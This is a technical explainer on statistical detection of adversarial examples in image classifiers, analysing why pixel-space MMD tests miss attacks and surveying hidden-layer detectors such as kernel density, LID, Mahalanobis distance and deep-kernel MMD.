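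In this version of their replication, Gao and colleagues left the kernel's bandwidth untuned, as in the 2017 studies. They also ran a version in which they chose the bandwidth to maximise test power. It used the same Gaussian kernel on the same raw pixels but detected both FGSM and Square much more often.

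## Why does a test on raw inputs overlook a small perturbation?

An MMD test on pixels misses small perturbations for two main reasons. First, an attack that moves each image only slightly can change the MMD only slightly, and chance differences between batches can hide a change that small. Second, the perturbations of different images tend to point in different directions, so much of their effect disappears when the test averages over a batch. A short calculation gives the size of the first effect. The second is harder to measure, but the published failures suggest it matters at least as much.

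### The largest MMD a perturbation can cause

Write φ(x) for the similarity bump centred on an input x, so that MMD is the distance between the average bumps of two distributions. Consider first how far a single bump moves when an attacker adds a perturbation δ to x. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth σ, every input has similarity 1 with itself, so

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖² = 1 + 1 − 2k(x, x + δ) = 2 − 2 exp(−‖δ‖² / 2σ²).

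Because 1 − exp(−a) is never larger than a, the right-hand side is at most ‖δ‖²/σ². The bump therefore moves by at most ‖δ‖/σ. The distance between two averages cannot exceed the average distance between their paired members, which gives

MMD ≤ (average L2 size of the perturbation) / σ.

This limit holds for every attack, including one whose author has never heard of the test.

Applying it to CIFAR-10 requires two estimates. The first is the size of the perturbation, which Carlini and Wagner don't report for the images in their MMD experiment. They measured an average of 0.169 on one undefended network, but elsewhere they describe a perturbation of 1.1 as five times larger than normal, which implies about 0.22. This calculation uses 0.22 because a larger perturbation is easier for the test to detect.

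The second estimate is the bandwidth, which the median rule sets to the median distance between two images. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of roughly 0.25, so two unrelated images are about √(2 × 3,072 × 0.25²) ≈ 19.6 apart. The median is probably a little lower, say 19.

With these values, the MMD is at most 0.22 / 19 ≈ 0.0116, and its square is at most about 0.00013.

### How much the estimate varies by chance

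Two clean batches do not give an estimate of exactly zero, and an attack has to stand out from this chance variation. Gretton and colleagues calculate the variation using a centred kernel, which takes the similarity of x and x′, subtracts each one's average similarity to all inputs, and adds back the overall average. Using the centred kernel in the unbiased estimate does not change its value, because the extra terms cancel.

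When both batches are clean, the centred similarities average zero and different pairs are uncorrelated, so their variances simply add up. Call the average squared value of the centred kernel v, and its square root the spread. With n images in each batch:

- The average within each batch covers n(n − 1)/2 different pairs, so its variance is about 2v/n². The two batches together contribute 4v/n².
- The average between the batches covers n² pairs, so its variance is v/n². The formula doubles this average, which quadruples the variance to 4v/n².

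The total variance is 8v/n², so the standard deviation of the estimated MMD² is about 2.8 × spread / n. The large-sample formula that Gretton and colleagues prove gives the same result.

Suppose, for illustration, that the spread is 0.1. With 100 images per batch, the estimate's standard deviation is about 0.0028, which is about twenty times the largest squared MMD that the CIFAR-10 perturbation could cause. No test based on this estimate could reliably detect the attack from 100 images.

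With 10,000 images, the standard deviation falls to about 0.000028, and the limit of 0.00013 is nearly five times larger. The small size of the perturbation alone therefore doesn't explain why the test missed the attack at this sample size.

The same calculation gives mixed results for the other published experiments. The table uses an assumed spread of 0.1 throughout and a typical distance of about 10 between MNIST digits, which is also an estimate.

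| Attack and data | Images per batch | L2 size | Largest possible MMD² | Chance variation | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.00013 | 0.000028 | 5 | Missed |
| Carlini–Wagner, MNIST | 100 | 2.05 | 0.042 | 0.0028 | 15 | Missed |
| FGSM, CIFAR-10, ε = 6/255 | 500 | 1.3 | 0.0047 | 0.00057 | 8 | Missed |
| FGSM, CIFAR-10, ε = 20/255 | 500 | 4.3 | 0.052 | 0.00057 | 92 | Missed |
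| FGSM, MNIST, ε = 0.275 | 50 | up to 7.7 | 0.59 | 0.0057 | 105 | Detected |

The upper limit on the MMD is high enough to allow detection in every row, but the test succeeded only in the last one. In the other four experiments, the actual MMD was probably far below the limit.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment with 10,000 images, the test may also have missed the attack because the clean sample contained the adversarial images' originals. Carlini and Wagner do not say which clean images they used, but they made the adversarial images from all 10,000 test images. If the clean sample was also the test set, the two samples would share nearly all their chance variation and could differ less than most random reshufflings of the pooled images. A permutation test would then be much less likely to detect the attack than it would with independent samples.

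### Perturbations that cancel out

A one-dimensional example shows how far the actual MMD can fall below the limit. All the clean inputs are at 0, the bandwidth is 1, and the attacker moves each input by 0.1. If every input moves to the right, the squared MMD is about 0.01, almost exactly the limit. If half move right and half move left, it is about 0.000074, more than 130 times smaller, although each input has moved just as far.

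In the second case, the effects of bumps moving right and left nearly cancel in the mean embedding. Only a slight widening of the distribution remains, and for small perturbations this has a much weaker effect than a shift.

The same thing happens with images when the direction of the perturbation depends little on the image. The MMD then depends mainly on the pixel-by-pixel average of the perturbations. If the perturbations point in many directions, this average is much smaller than a typical perturbation.

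Suppose the average perturbation on CIFAR-10 has length 0.022, a tenth of the length of the individual perturbations. The limit on the squared MMD then falls a hundredfold to about 0.0000013, roughly a twentieth of the chance variation at 10,000 images. Reducing the chance variation to that level would take more than 200,000 images in each sample, but CIFAR-10 has only 60,000. Moderate cancellation among the perturbations is therefore enough to explain why the test fails with 10,000 images.

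The Carlini–Wagner attack perturbs each image separately, starting from different images and aiming at different classes, and nothing in it prevents the perturbations from cancelling when averaged. Some of them probably share a direction, for example when the attack pushes many pictures of cats towards the same class, so they are unlikely to cancel completely. Carlini and Wagner do not report the average perturbation, which would show how much they cancelled.

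The distances that Grosse and colleagues measured on MNIST are indirect evidence that perturbations cancel across images. JSMA changed about 20 pixels per digit. If it changed each from black to white, its perturbations had an L2 size of about √20 ≈ 4.5. FGSM with ε = 0.07 has an L2 size of at most 28 × 0.07 ≈ 2. Based on size alone, JSMA should have raised the MMD more, but its MMD was 0.14, compared with 0.281 for FGSM. Cancellation would explain this, because JSMA picks different pixels for different digits, while FGSM changes nearly all of them every time. The comparison is inconclusive because Grosse and colleagues did not report L2 sizes and JSMA may have changed some pixels by less than the full range.

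The same explanation fits the decision-tree attack, which changes about one pixel per digit. Perturbations to different pixels are at right angles to each other, so if the attack spreads its changes to different digits evenly over 20 pixels, the average perturbation has a twentieth of the squared length of a single one. For a full black-to-white change, this lowers the limit on the squared MMD from 0.01 to 0.0005, about the size of the chance variation with 500 digits. Sorting the digits by class may have helped because digits of one class often reach the same leaf of the tree, where the attack changes the same pixel.

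Statistical theory supports this. *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension* (2019) studies tests based on distances between points, in settings with many dimensions and few samples. It finds that Gaussian MMD and energy distance mainly detect differences in the mean and variance of individual coordinates, which for images are individual pixels. When those means and variances match, the tests have little power to detect other differences. The paper recommends adding up absolute differences across coordinates instead of using Euclidean distance, which makes it possible to detect other differences in the distributions of individual coordinates.

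An attack whose perturbations cancel out leaves the mean of each pixel almost unchanged. It does increase the variance, but a perturbation of size 0.22 spread over 3,072 values adds only about 0.22² / 3,072 ≈ 0.000016 to the variance of each value. That is roughly 0.025% of the existing variance, which is about 0.0625.

By contrast, FGSM perturbations on MNIST are large. With ε = 0.275, their L2 size can reach 7.7, which is comparable to the distance between two unrelated digits. Their changes to the blank border also don't easily cancel out. A border pixel that is always black has no variance, so changing it by 0.275 in either direction raises the variance from zero to about 0.076. If the attacker's software resets negative intensities to zero, border pixels can only get lighter, so their mean rises too.

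FGSM on CIFAR-10 falls in between. The perturbations that Gao and colleagues used would add about 1% to 10% to the variance of a typical pixel, if the changes are unrelated to the pixel's original value. The test still missed the upper end, which is not a tiny change. Gao and colleagues detected far more of these attacks after tuning the bandwidth, so cancellation was not the only problem.

### Why a smaller bandwidth is no simple cure

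The limit on the MMD is the size of the perturbation divided by the bandwidth, which suggests choosing a very small bandwidth. The difficulty is that the kernel then treats almost every pair of images as completely dissimilar:

| Bandwidth | Similarity of two images 19 apart | Limit on MMD² for a perturbation of 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.61 | 0.00013 |
| 9.5 | 0.14 | 0.00054 |
| 4 | 0.000013 | 0.003 |
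| 1 | about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 0.048 |

The limit in the last column rises, but the MMD cannot rise with it because the squared MMD cannot exceed the average similarity within the clean data plus the average similarity within the adversarial data. At a bandwidth of 1, both averages are close to zero, so the squared MMD is too.

Distances between real images vary instead of all being 19, and with a small bandwidth the result depends on the few pairs that are unusually close. Chance variation shrinks along with the similarities, so a low MMD doesn't necessarily mean the test has low power. But a test that gets nearly all its information from a handful of pairs needs a very large batch.

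A narrow kernel would easily reveal a shift of 0.22 if the defender could compare each adversarial image with its original. The defender doesn't have the originals, and the nearest clean image in the reference set is usually much further away than 0.22.

The median rule has the opposite weakness. *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* (2021) explains that the rule gives the test low power when two distributions differ at a scale far from the median distance. The Carlini–Wagner perturbations on CIFAR-10 are an extreme case, at about 1% of that distance.

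The best bandwidth is therefore a compromise that depends on the attack, and choosing it well can make a large difference. Gao and colleagues tuned the bandwidth on 500 clean and 500 adversarial images, then tested on other images. They still consider the Gaussian kernel too limited for images, because it applies the same measure of similarity everywhere instead of concentrating on the regions where the two distributions differ. They instead learned a kernel from the features of a trained network.

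### How power falls with dimension

Images also have thousands of dimensions, which can weaken an MMD test. Some researchers thought MMD would avoid this problem because the error in estimating it does not grow with the number of dimensions. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) agree about the error, but show in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that the MMD itself can shrink towards zero as dimensions are added, so an error of the same size makes it harder to detect.

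Whether power falls depends on how the difference between the distributions changes as the dimension grows. Reddi and colleagues propose holding constant the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, because it governs how hard it is for any test to distinguish them. In their main example, two Gaussian distributions differ by a shift of 1 in the first coordinate and are identical in all the others. Power fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried, and the median rule did best. Power also fell when the distributions differed only in the variance of one coordinate.

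The median rule isn't always the best choice. When Reddi and colleagues used Laplace distributions and a Laplace kernel instead of Gaussian ones, larger bandwidths worked better, although power still fell.

Gretton and colleagues had earlier found that dimension barely affected power in a similar experiment. Reddi and colleagues attribute the different result to the choice of shift. Gretton and colleagues moved every coordinate by 1, so each added dimension provided more evidence. FGSM resembles that experiment if it moves a given pixel in the same direction in most images. If the direction varies from image to image, the extra dimensions provide much less evidence.

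For two Gaussian distributions whose centres are a distance D apart, with d independent coordinates of standard deviation τ, Reddi and colleagues derive the approximation

MMD² ≈ D² / (σ² (1 + 2τ²/σ²)^(d/2 + 1)).

(They define their kernel without the factor of 2 in the exponent, but this formula is correct for the version with it, which is the one used here.)

If the bandwidth equals the typical distance between points, τ√(2d), and every input moves in the same direction, the formula gives a squared MMD of about 0.6 × D²/σ², or 60% of the limit derived above. In 3,072 dimensions, reducing the bandwidth to a tenth of that distance makes the squared MMD about 10¹⁹ times smaller. Increasing the bandwidth well beyond that distance also reduces the MMD, but far more gradually.

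To turn this into a statement about detection, divide the MMD² by the chance variation. With a bandwidth around the typical distance or larger, the spread of the centred kernel is about 0.6 × τ²√d/σ² at the typical distance, and the ratio comes to roughly

n × D² / (2.8 × τ² × √d).

The number of inputs needed does not depend on the bandwidth, because changing the bandwidth scales the signal and the chance variation equally. For the same shift, raising the dimension from 784 to 3,072 doubles the number of inputs needed. Pixels are strongly correlated, so this exact figure does not apply to photographs.

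Two theoretical papers find that, under some conditions, the choice of bandwidth makes little difference. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) studies a faster version of the MMD test on distributions that differ only in their means. It proves that all Gaussian bandwidths of order √d or larger, including the median choice, behave alike. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (2022) finds that neither the kernel nor the bandwidth affects the power against a difference in means when the sample size grows more slowly than the dimension.

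The improvement that Gao and colleagues got from tuning does not necessarily contradict these results. The theory covers only differences in means, and adversarial images may differ from clean ones in other ways that a test with a better bandwidth can detect. The untuned bandwidth may also have been too small for the first result to apply. But if an attack's only effect is a small shift in the average image, no choice of bandwidth will help much.

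### A small change in pixels, a large change in output

An attack can change a network's answer while changing each pixel only slightly. Goodfellow and colleagues explained this using a weighted sum. For example, if a score is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values and the weights have an average magnitude of 0.1, shifting each value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score adds 0.01 × 0.1 × 3,072 ≈ 3.1, which is enough to overcome a lead of 3 between two logits. The L2 size of the perturbation is only about 0.55, or 3% of the typical distance between CIFAR-10 images.

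Conversely, moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can change thousands of values substantially without changing what it shows. Pixel distance is therefore a poor guide to whether a change matters to the classifier. Carlini and Wagner point out that simple methods don't classify images well from raw pixels, so there was little reason to expect them to detect attacks well from the same data.

An attack is harder to keep small in the layers near the output. The last layer of a typical classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of the numbers in the penultimate layer. Suppose the original class's logit is 3 higher than that of the attacker's target class, and the difference between the two classes' weight vectors has length 2. To close that gap, the attack must move the penultimate-layer numbers by a Euclidean distance of at least 3 / 2 = 1.5. The attack must also change the pixels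 by some minimum amount, but that amount may be tiny compared with the differences between images, because the earlier layers can amplify a perturbation.

Gao and colleagues found that in ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers, the MMD between clean and adversarial images was larger at the late layers than at the early ones. They report the largest difference at the penultimate layer.

This minimum applies to each image separately and does not guarantee that a test will detect the batch. If the network classifies an adversarial 4 as a 9, the image's internal representation must lie outside the region where the network puts 4s, but it may lie among the representations of ordinary 9s.

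## How do detectors use a network's internal activity, and did the failed test lead to them?

Researchers had already published at least three detectors that read a network's hidden layers by the time Carlini and Wagner reported the pixel test's failure in May 2017, so that failure did not start the search for attacks in internal activity. Most researchers who later built such detectors gave reasons unrelated to the MMD test.

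The main detectors that use a network's internal activity test one input at a time. For example, they check for signs that an altered 4 the network classifies as a 9 differs from ordinary 9s.

Researchers report results as the share of adversarial inputs that the detector catches at a given false-alarm rate, or as the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a higher suspicion score to a random adversarial input than to a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect detector reaches 100%.

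### A class reserved for adversarial inputs

Grosse and colleagues built their extra class, which was meant to identify individual adversarial inputs, in three steps:

1. Train a classifier on clean data.
2. Attack it to produce adversarial versions of the training inputs.
3. Train a new classifier on both sets, with an additional class for all the adversarial inputs. Two-thirds of each training batch is clean and one-third adversarial.

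With N ordinary classes, the new network computes N + 1 logits, z₁ to z_N₊₁, and softmax turns them into scores as usual:

score of class i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_N₊₁)).

The defender rejects an input when class N + 1 has the highest score, without computing a separate statistic. The network itself learns what distinguishes adversarial inputs.

Grosse and colleagues then attacked the new classifier. On MNIST, it put 99.91% of FGSM digits (ε = 0.28) in the extra class. It caught 83.76% of JSMA digits with up to 80 changed pixels, and 16.22% fooled it. Accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, and the classifier wrongly rejected about 0.5% of them. On the Android applications, the extra class stopped neither attack, although JSMA had to change 5.8 features on average instead of 2.3.

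The results also depended on which attack the network was trained on. A network trained on JSMA digits caught 96.6% of FGSM digits at ε = 0.275. A network trained on FGSM digits caught only 9.63% of JSMA digits, and the other 90.37% fooled it.

Carlini and Wagner trained the classifier with the extra class on examples from their own attack. On MNIST, it detected 98.5% of new adversarial examples when the attack wasn't designed to evade it. On CIFAR-10, it detected 70% but also rejected 40% of clean images.

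### Principal components of hidden layers

Li and Li (2016) examined hidden layers directly in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, two months before Grosse and colleagues published. They started from the problem that in a space with tens of thousands of dimensions, nearly every new image is far from all the training images, so it is hard to tell which ones are abnormal. They argued that a network's learned filters should help because they reduce the number of dimensions efficiently.

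They applied principal component analysis to the 14th layer of VGG, an image classifier, using 50,000 photographs from the ImageNet collection. They compared these with 4,000 adversarial images made with L-BFGS, an early attack based on optimisation. On the first two components, the adversarial images were mixed in with the clean ones. On the last components, where clean images hardly vary, some adversarial images were five or ten standard deviations from the mean. Hendrycks and Gimpel found a similar pattern in MNIST pixels.

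A classifier that used these last components separated the two kinds with more than 99% accuracy, but Li and Li abandoned it. The last components contribute almost nothing to the network's answer, so an attacker who knew of the detector could remove the traces without making the attack fail.

They also wanted statistics that work on a single image. A convolutional layer applies the same K filters at every position in an image, which gives K numbers per position. Li and Li treated the positions as a sample, so that one image supplies its own batch. For each principal component j of the layer's output, they computed

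x_j = average over positions of |z_j| / s_j,

where z_j is the value of component j at a position and s_j is its standard deviation on clean images. They added the minimum, the maximum and the quartiles of each filter's output.

The detector then runs the image through a chain of linear classifiers, one per layer. If a classifier labels the image clean with high confidence, the image passes. Otherwise, the detector adds the next layer's statistics to those already collected and runs the next classifier. It flags an image only if the image passes at no layer. In early experiments on VGG, more than 80% of clean images could pass at the first layer.

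With 2,000 L-BFGS images for training, the chain classified 90.7% of test images correctly on VGG-16. On AlexNet, an older network with fewer layers, it classified 83.4% correctly, with an AUC of 90.7%.

Carlini and Wagner retrained the detector on their own attack and got much worse results. The first layer's classifier caught 62% of adversarial digits on MNIST with a false-alarm rate of 37%, and 56% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10 with a false-alarm rate of 40%. They also report false-alarm rates of 92% and 98% for the whole chain, but these figures are doubtful because they describe a chain that rejects an image if any layer flags it, whereas the original design accepts an image as soon as any layer classifies it as normal. Adding layers raises the false-alarm rate under their rule but lowers it under the original one. The detector would still have failed under the original rule, because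 layers this weak would also have let most of the attacks through.

### Kernel density and dropout

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that natural images lie on a curved surface within the space of all possible images, and that attacks push images off it. They worked in the last hidden layer because they expected the surface to have fewer dimensions and less curvature there than in pixel space.

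Write h(x) for the numbers that the network computes for input x at this layer, and suppose it classifies x as t. The kernel density of x is

K(x) = sum over training inputs s of class t of exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²).

A low K(x) means that x is far from the training inputs of the class the network assigned it to. Dividing K(x) by the number of those training inputs gives an estimate of the class's mean embedding at h(x). The MMD test compares two mean embeddings and needs a batch of inputs to estimate the second. Kernel density uses only one, estimated entirely from training data, so it can score a single input.

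Density is less useful when an adversarial input ends up very close to the wrong class. For these cases Feinman and colleagues measured how stable the network's answer is. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. If the defender leaves it on after training, the network can give a different list of class scores y each time it processes the same input. Over 50 runs, the uncertainty is

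U(x) = average of ‖y‖² − ‖average of y‖².

If every run gives the same scores, U is zero. If half the runs are certain that the image is a 4 and the other half are certain it is a 9, the average of ‖y‖² is 1, the average scores for 4 and 9 are ½ each, and U = 1 − (¼ + ¼) = 0.5.

The two measures complement each other, as results for the BIM attack on CIFAR-10 show. When the attack stopped as soon as the network misclassified the image, uncertainty rose for 83.4% of images and density fell for 76.4%. When the attack continued well past that point, the network gave its wrong answer with high confidence, so uncertainty rose for only 4.0% of images, but density fell for 98.8%.

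A logistic regression, a simple model that learns a weight for each measure, combined the two. These are its AUC scores:

| Data | FGSM | BIM, stopped early | BIM, continued | JSMA | Carlini–Wagner | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.6% | 97.2% | 82.1% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.2% | 81.1% | 95.4% | 91.5% | 92.2% | 85.5% |
| SVHN | 89.0% | 82.1% | 99.9% | 91.3% | 92.8% | 90.2% |

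Feinman and colleagues call their method oblivious to the attack. Neither measure needs adversarial examples, but the logistic regression does, and the team trained it on examples from all four attacks.

Their version of the Carlini–Wagner attack was also easier to detect than the one the MMD test missed. It limits how many pixels change, and its perturbations on CIFAR-10 had an average L2 size of 2.70, about 16 times the 0.169 that Carlini and Wagner measured for their L2 version.

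Carlini and Wagner tested both measures against the L2 version. Kernel density detected the attack on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density in their wrong class than the originals had in their own. Using the last hidden layer was therefore not enough to catch the attack that the pixel test had missed. Dropout uncertainty, which measures the stability of the network's answer, worked well, at least until the attacker adapted. It caught 75% of the adversarial images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

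### Local intrinsic dimensionality

The weaknesses of kernel density led to the next detector design. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a clean and an adversarial point with the same kernel density, the same number of near neighbours and the same average distance to them. The two points differ in how quickly new neighbours appear as one moves outwards from each point.

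That growth rate is a measure of dimension. Doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by 4, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 8. In general, if the volume grows from V₁ to V₂ as the radius grows from r₁ to r₂, the dimension is

ln(V₂ / V₁) / ln(r₂ / r₁).

For the ball this gives ln 8 / ln 2 = 3. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) applies the same idea to data by replacing the volume with the proportion of data points within distance r. Ma and colleagues estimate it from the distances r₁ to r_k between an input and its k nearest neighbours:

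LID = −1 / (average of ln(rᵢ / r_k) over the k neighbours).

If an input has four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the average logarithm of each distance divided by the largest is −0.592, and the LID is about 1.7. If the distances are 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the average is −0.080 and the LID is about 12.5. In the second case, no neighbour is close and all four are at similar distances, which is typical of high-dimensional space.

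Ma and colleagues expected adversarial inputs to have a high LID. Clean inputs lie on a surface with relatively few dimensions. An attack can move an input in any direction, so the input usually leaves the surface. Its neighbours then tend to come from several parts of the data. In the example with equal densities, the LID was 1.53 for the clean point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

The detector calculates the LID at each layer and passes the values to a trained classifier. Comparing an input with the whole training set would be slow, but using its 20 nearest neighbours in a random sample of 100 clean inputs was enough to separate clean from adversarial inputs. Across five attacks and three image datasets, the detector generally outperformed earlier ones, including one based on kernel density. The gap in LID between clean and adversarial inputs was wider in deeper layers.

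Ma and colleagues left attacks with different confidence settings to future work. Two months later, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) reported in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* that LID had limits when attack confidence varied and was ineffective when the attacker had made the adversarial examples on a different network. The second limitation is serious because attackers without access to a model commonly work on a substitute.

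### Distance to the class means

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, were concerned that softmax scores can be very confident even for inputs far from anything in the training data. They measured that distance directly, in the network's features. If μ_c is the average representation of class c, and Σ is a matrix that records how the features vary together within a class, the score is

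M(x) = the maximum, over all classes c, of −(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures each deviation from the mean relative to the normal variation in that direction. Take two uncorrelated features with standard deviations of 5 and 0.5. An input that differs from the mean by 5 in the first feature alone has a squared distance of (5 / 5)² = 1. An input that differs by 2 in the second alone has a squared distance of (2 / 0.5)² = 16, so it is far more suspicious, even though it is closer to the mean in Euclidean distance.

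The score assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that such data lead to class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. Other kinds of data can too, so the assumption is plausible but not proven. To check it, they classified images by the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance, which was as accurate as the network's softmax layer.

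Before scoring an input, the full detector changes each pixel by a small ε in the direction that raises the score, using the FGSM method for defense. Lee and colleagues found that this can separate normal inputs from abnormal ones more clearly. The detector also computes a score at every layer and combines the scores in a weighted sum, with weights from a logistic regression.

On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet classifier and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector caught 95.8% of Carlini–Wagner images, compared with 82.9% for LID. Lee and colleagues report that even when tuned on FGSM alone, it could detect BIM, the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool, an attack that searches for the nearest class boundary.

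Later work cast doubt on the explanation, though not on the results. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) tested a version that ignores the classes and measures distance from the overall mean. This version detected adversarial examples as well as the original did, so closeness to a class mean cannot explain why the method works.

Another possible reason is that the Mahalanobis distance gives the most weight to components along which clean data hardly vary, where Li and Li had found the traces of attacks. The squared distance is the sum, over all principal components, of the squared deviation divided by the variance, so a deviation of a given size counts more when the variance is smaller. If this is the reason, an attacker may be able to remove the evidence. Li and Li had given up their first classifier because of that risk.

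Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) name Lee and colleagues as the inspiration for *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*. But they argue that a single matrix Σ for all classes ignores real differences between the classes, and that a few corrupted training inputs can distort it. They instead give each class its own matrix and estimate it from the most tightly clustered subset of the data. One variant discards whole inputs, and another discards only individual numbers within an input. They use the resulting distances to detect adversarial examples and text written by language models.

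In their survey, Aldahdooh and colleagues classify hidden-layer PCA, kernel density, LID and the Mahalanobis detector as supervised, meaning that defenders build them using adversarial examples. They warn that such detectors may miss new attacks. They also list every design described so far, except the Mahalanobis detector, as circumvented by attackers.

### Testing several layers together

Most of these detectors either use one layer or use a trained model to weight the layers. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020) treats combining the layers as a separate statistical problem. Its method, JTLA, computes a test statistic at each layer, and the defender can use statistics from earlier detectors.

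Statistics from different layers have different scales, so JTLA converts them to p-values. The usual estimate for layer ℓ is

p_ℓ(x) = the share of clean inputs whose statistic at layer ℓ is at least as extreme as that of x.

A small p-value means the same thing at every layer, so the defender can combine p-values across layers. Suppose three layers give p-values of 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08. None is significant at the 0.05 level, but if the layers were independent, the statistician Ronald Fisher's rule would give a combined p-value of about 0.014. Layers of one network are not independent, since each computes its numbers from the one before, so a defender would have to set the threshold using clean inputs.

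JTLA also tests pairs of layers. An adversarial 4 may look like an ordinary 4 at an early layer and like an ordinary 9 at a late one. A test of either layer alone would miss it, but the combination is rare among clean digits.

The evaluation covered strong attacks, including an adaptive one that the researchers designed against JTLA, and they report that the method was effective.

### What the dates rule out

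The order of publication, together with the reasons that the researchers gave, is as follows:

| Date | Work | Stated reason for using the network |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Li and Li, hidden-layer PCA | Learned filters reduce the dimension |
| February 2017 | Grosse and colleagues, extra class | A batch test cannot identify single inputs |
| March 2017 | Feinman and colleagues, density and dropout | The data have a simpler shape in deep layers |
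| May 2017 | Carlini and Wagner report the failure of the MMD test | – |
| January 2018 | Ma and colleagues, LID | Kernel density misses some attacks |
| July 2018 | Lee and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance | Softmax scores can be confident far from the training data |

Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues had also published a hidden-layer detector by February 2017. They attached a second neural network to the inner layers of a classifier and trained it to recognise attacks.

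The failure of the MMD test therefore cannot have prompted the first hidden-layer detectors. Li and Li published before the MMD test appeared. Feinman and colleagues published a month after it and do not cite it. They discuss only one other detector, by Metzen and colleagues, and object that it needs adversarial examples for training.

In a later version of their paper, Grosse and colleagues point out a limitation of hidden-layer detectors. Unlike their own MMD test, these detectors work only for the classifier whose activations they use. The extra class that Grosse and colleagues added to the classifier is less independent of the model than the test, but it can judge single inputs. Carlini and Wagner tested the extra class in the same study in which the MMD test failed, so it too was proposed before that failure.

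### What later researchers said about the failure

The failure could still have encouraged work that was already under way. Carlini and Wagner blamed the use of raw pixels and contrasted them with the meaningful features that networks extract. Readers could easily have taken this as advice to look at hidden layers.

But detectors that used hidden layers did almost as badly in the same study. Metzen and colleagues' detector caught 81% of Carlini and Wagner's attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 28%, compared with about 99% of simpler attacks. Hidden-layer PCA did badly on both image collections, and kernel density failed on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner considered randomisation, as in the dropout detector, the most promising direction for future work.

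The study did influence Ma and colleagues, but through a different result. They cite it as evidence that kernel density is useful, and then try to improve on kernel density. They mention the paper by Grosse and colleagues only in a list of earlier detectors. This citation shows that they knew of the paper, but it doesn't show whether the failure of its test led them to use hidden layers.

A more direct link appears in *Attack Agnostic Statistical Method for Adversarial Detection*, by Saha, Kumar and colleagues (2019). They took the two distances that Grosse and colleagues had used, MMD and energy distance, and applied them to a network's outputs instead of pixels. They say they did this because raw images have so many dimensions that the pixel test needs 50 to 100 images. They do not say that the pixel test misses strong attacks, and they do not cite the study in which Carlini and Wagner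 showed that it does.

Saha and colleagues compared the network's softmax outputs for each input with those for a reference set of clean images from the same class. With a single CIFAR-10 image, the AUC against the Carlini–Wagner attack was 94.2% for energy distance and 92.6% for MMD. Detection was easier than in practice because they removed every clean test image that the network misclassified. The network's accuracy was 71.8%, so this removed more than a quarter of the images, including many that the detector might have mistaken for attacks.

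Gao and colleagues, by contrast, did start from the failure in 2021, and their feature-based kernel was a direct response to it.

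## Does maximum mean discrepancy work when it compares internal features?

MMD detects far more attacks when it compares a classifier's internal features than it did on raw pixels with an untuned kernel. Features explain only part of the improvement, though, because better kernels also made the test stronger on raw pixels.

In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020), the first version of their paper, Gao and colleagues argued that clean and adversarial images do come from different distributions, and that earlier uses of the test had overlooked three things:

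- A Gaussian kernel on pixels is too simple to represent how the two kinds of image differ.
- Nobody had chosen the kernel to give the test as much power as possible.
- Adversarial images may depend on one another, while the permutation test assumes that they don't.

Their own test, SAMMD (semantic-aware MMD), changes the kernel, the tuning and the method for setting the threshold. "Semantic" refers to the features a trained classifier computes, which reflect an image's content more closely than its pixels do.

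### A kernel that combines features and pixels

The kernel's form comes from *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020). Feng Liu, the first author, also worked on SAMMD.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the weakness of a Gaussian kernel with two distributions of points in a plane, each made of nine clusters in the same places. The clusters are all round in one distribution but have different shapes in the other. A Gaussian kernel treats every cluster the same way, so a test that uses it needs many points to detect the difference. A better kernel would measure similarity differently in each cluster.

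They built such a kernel by passing the inputs through a neural network φ before comparing them:

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) · κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] · q(x, y).

Here κ is a Gaussian kernel on the network's features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. In SAMMD, φ(x) is the output of the penultimate layer of the classifier under attack.

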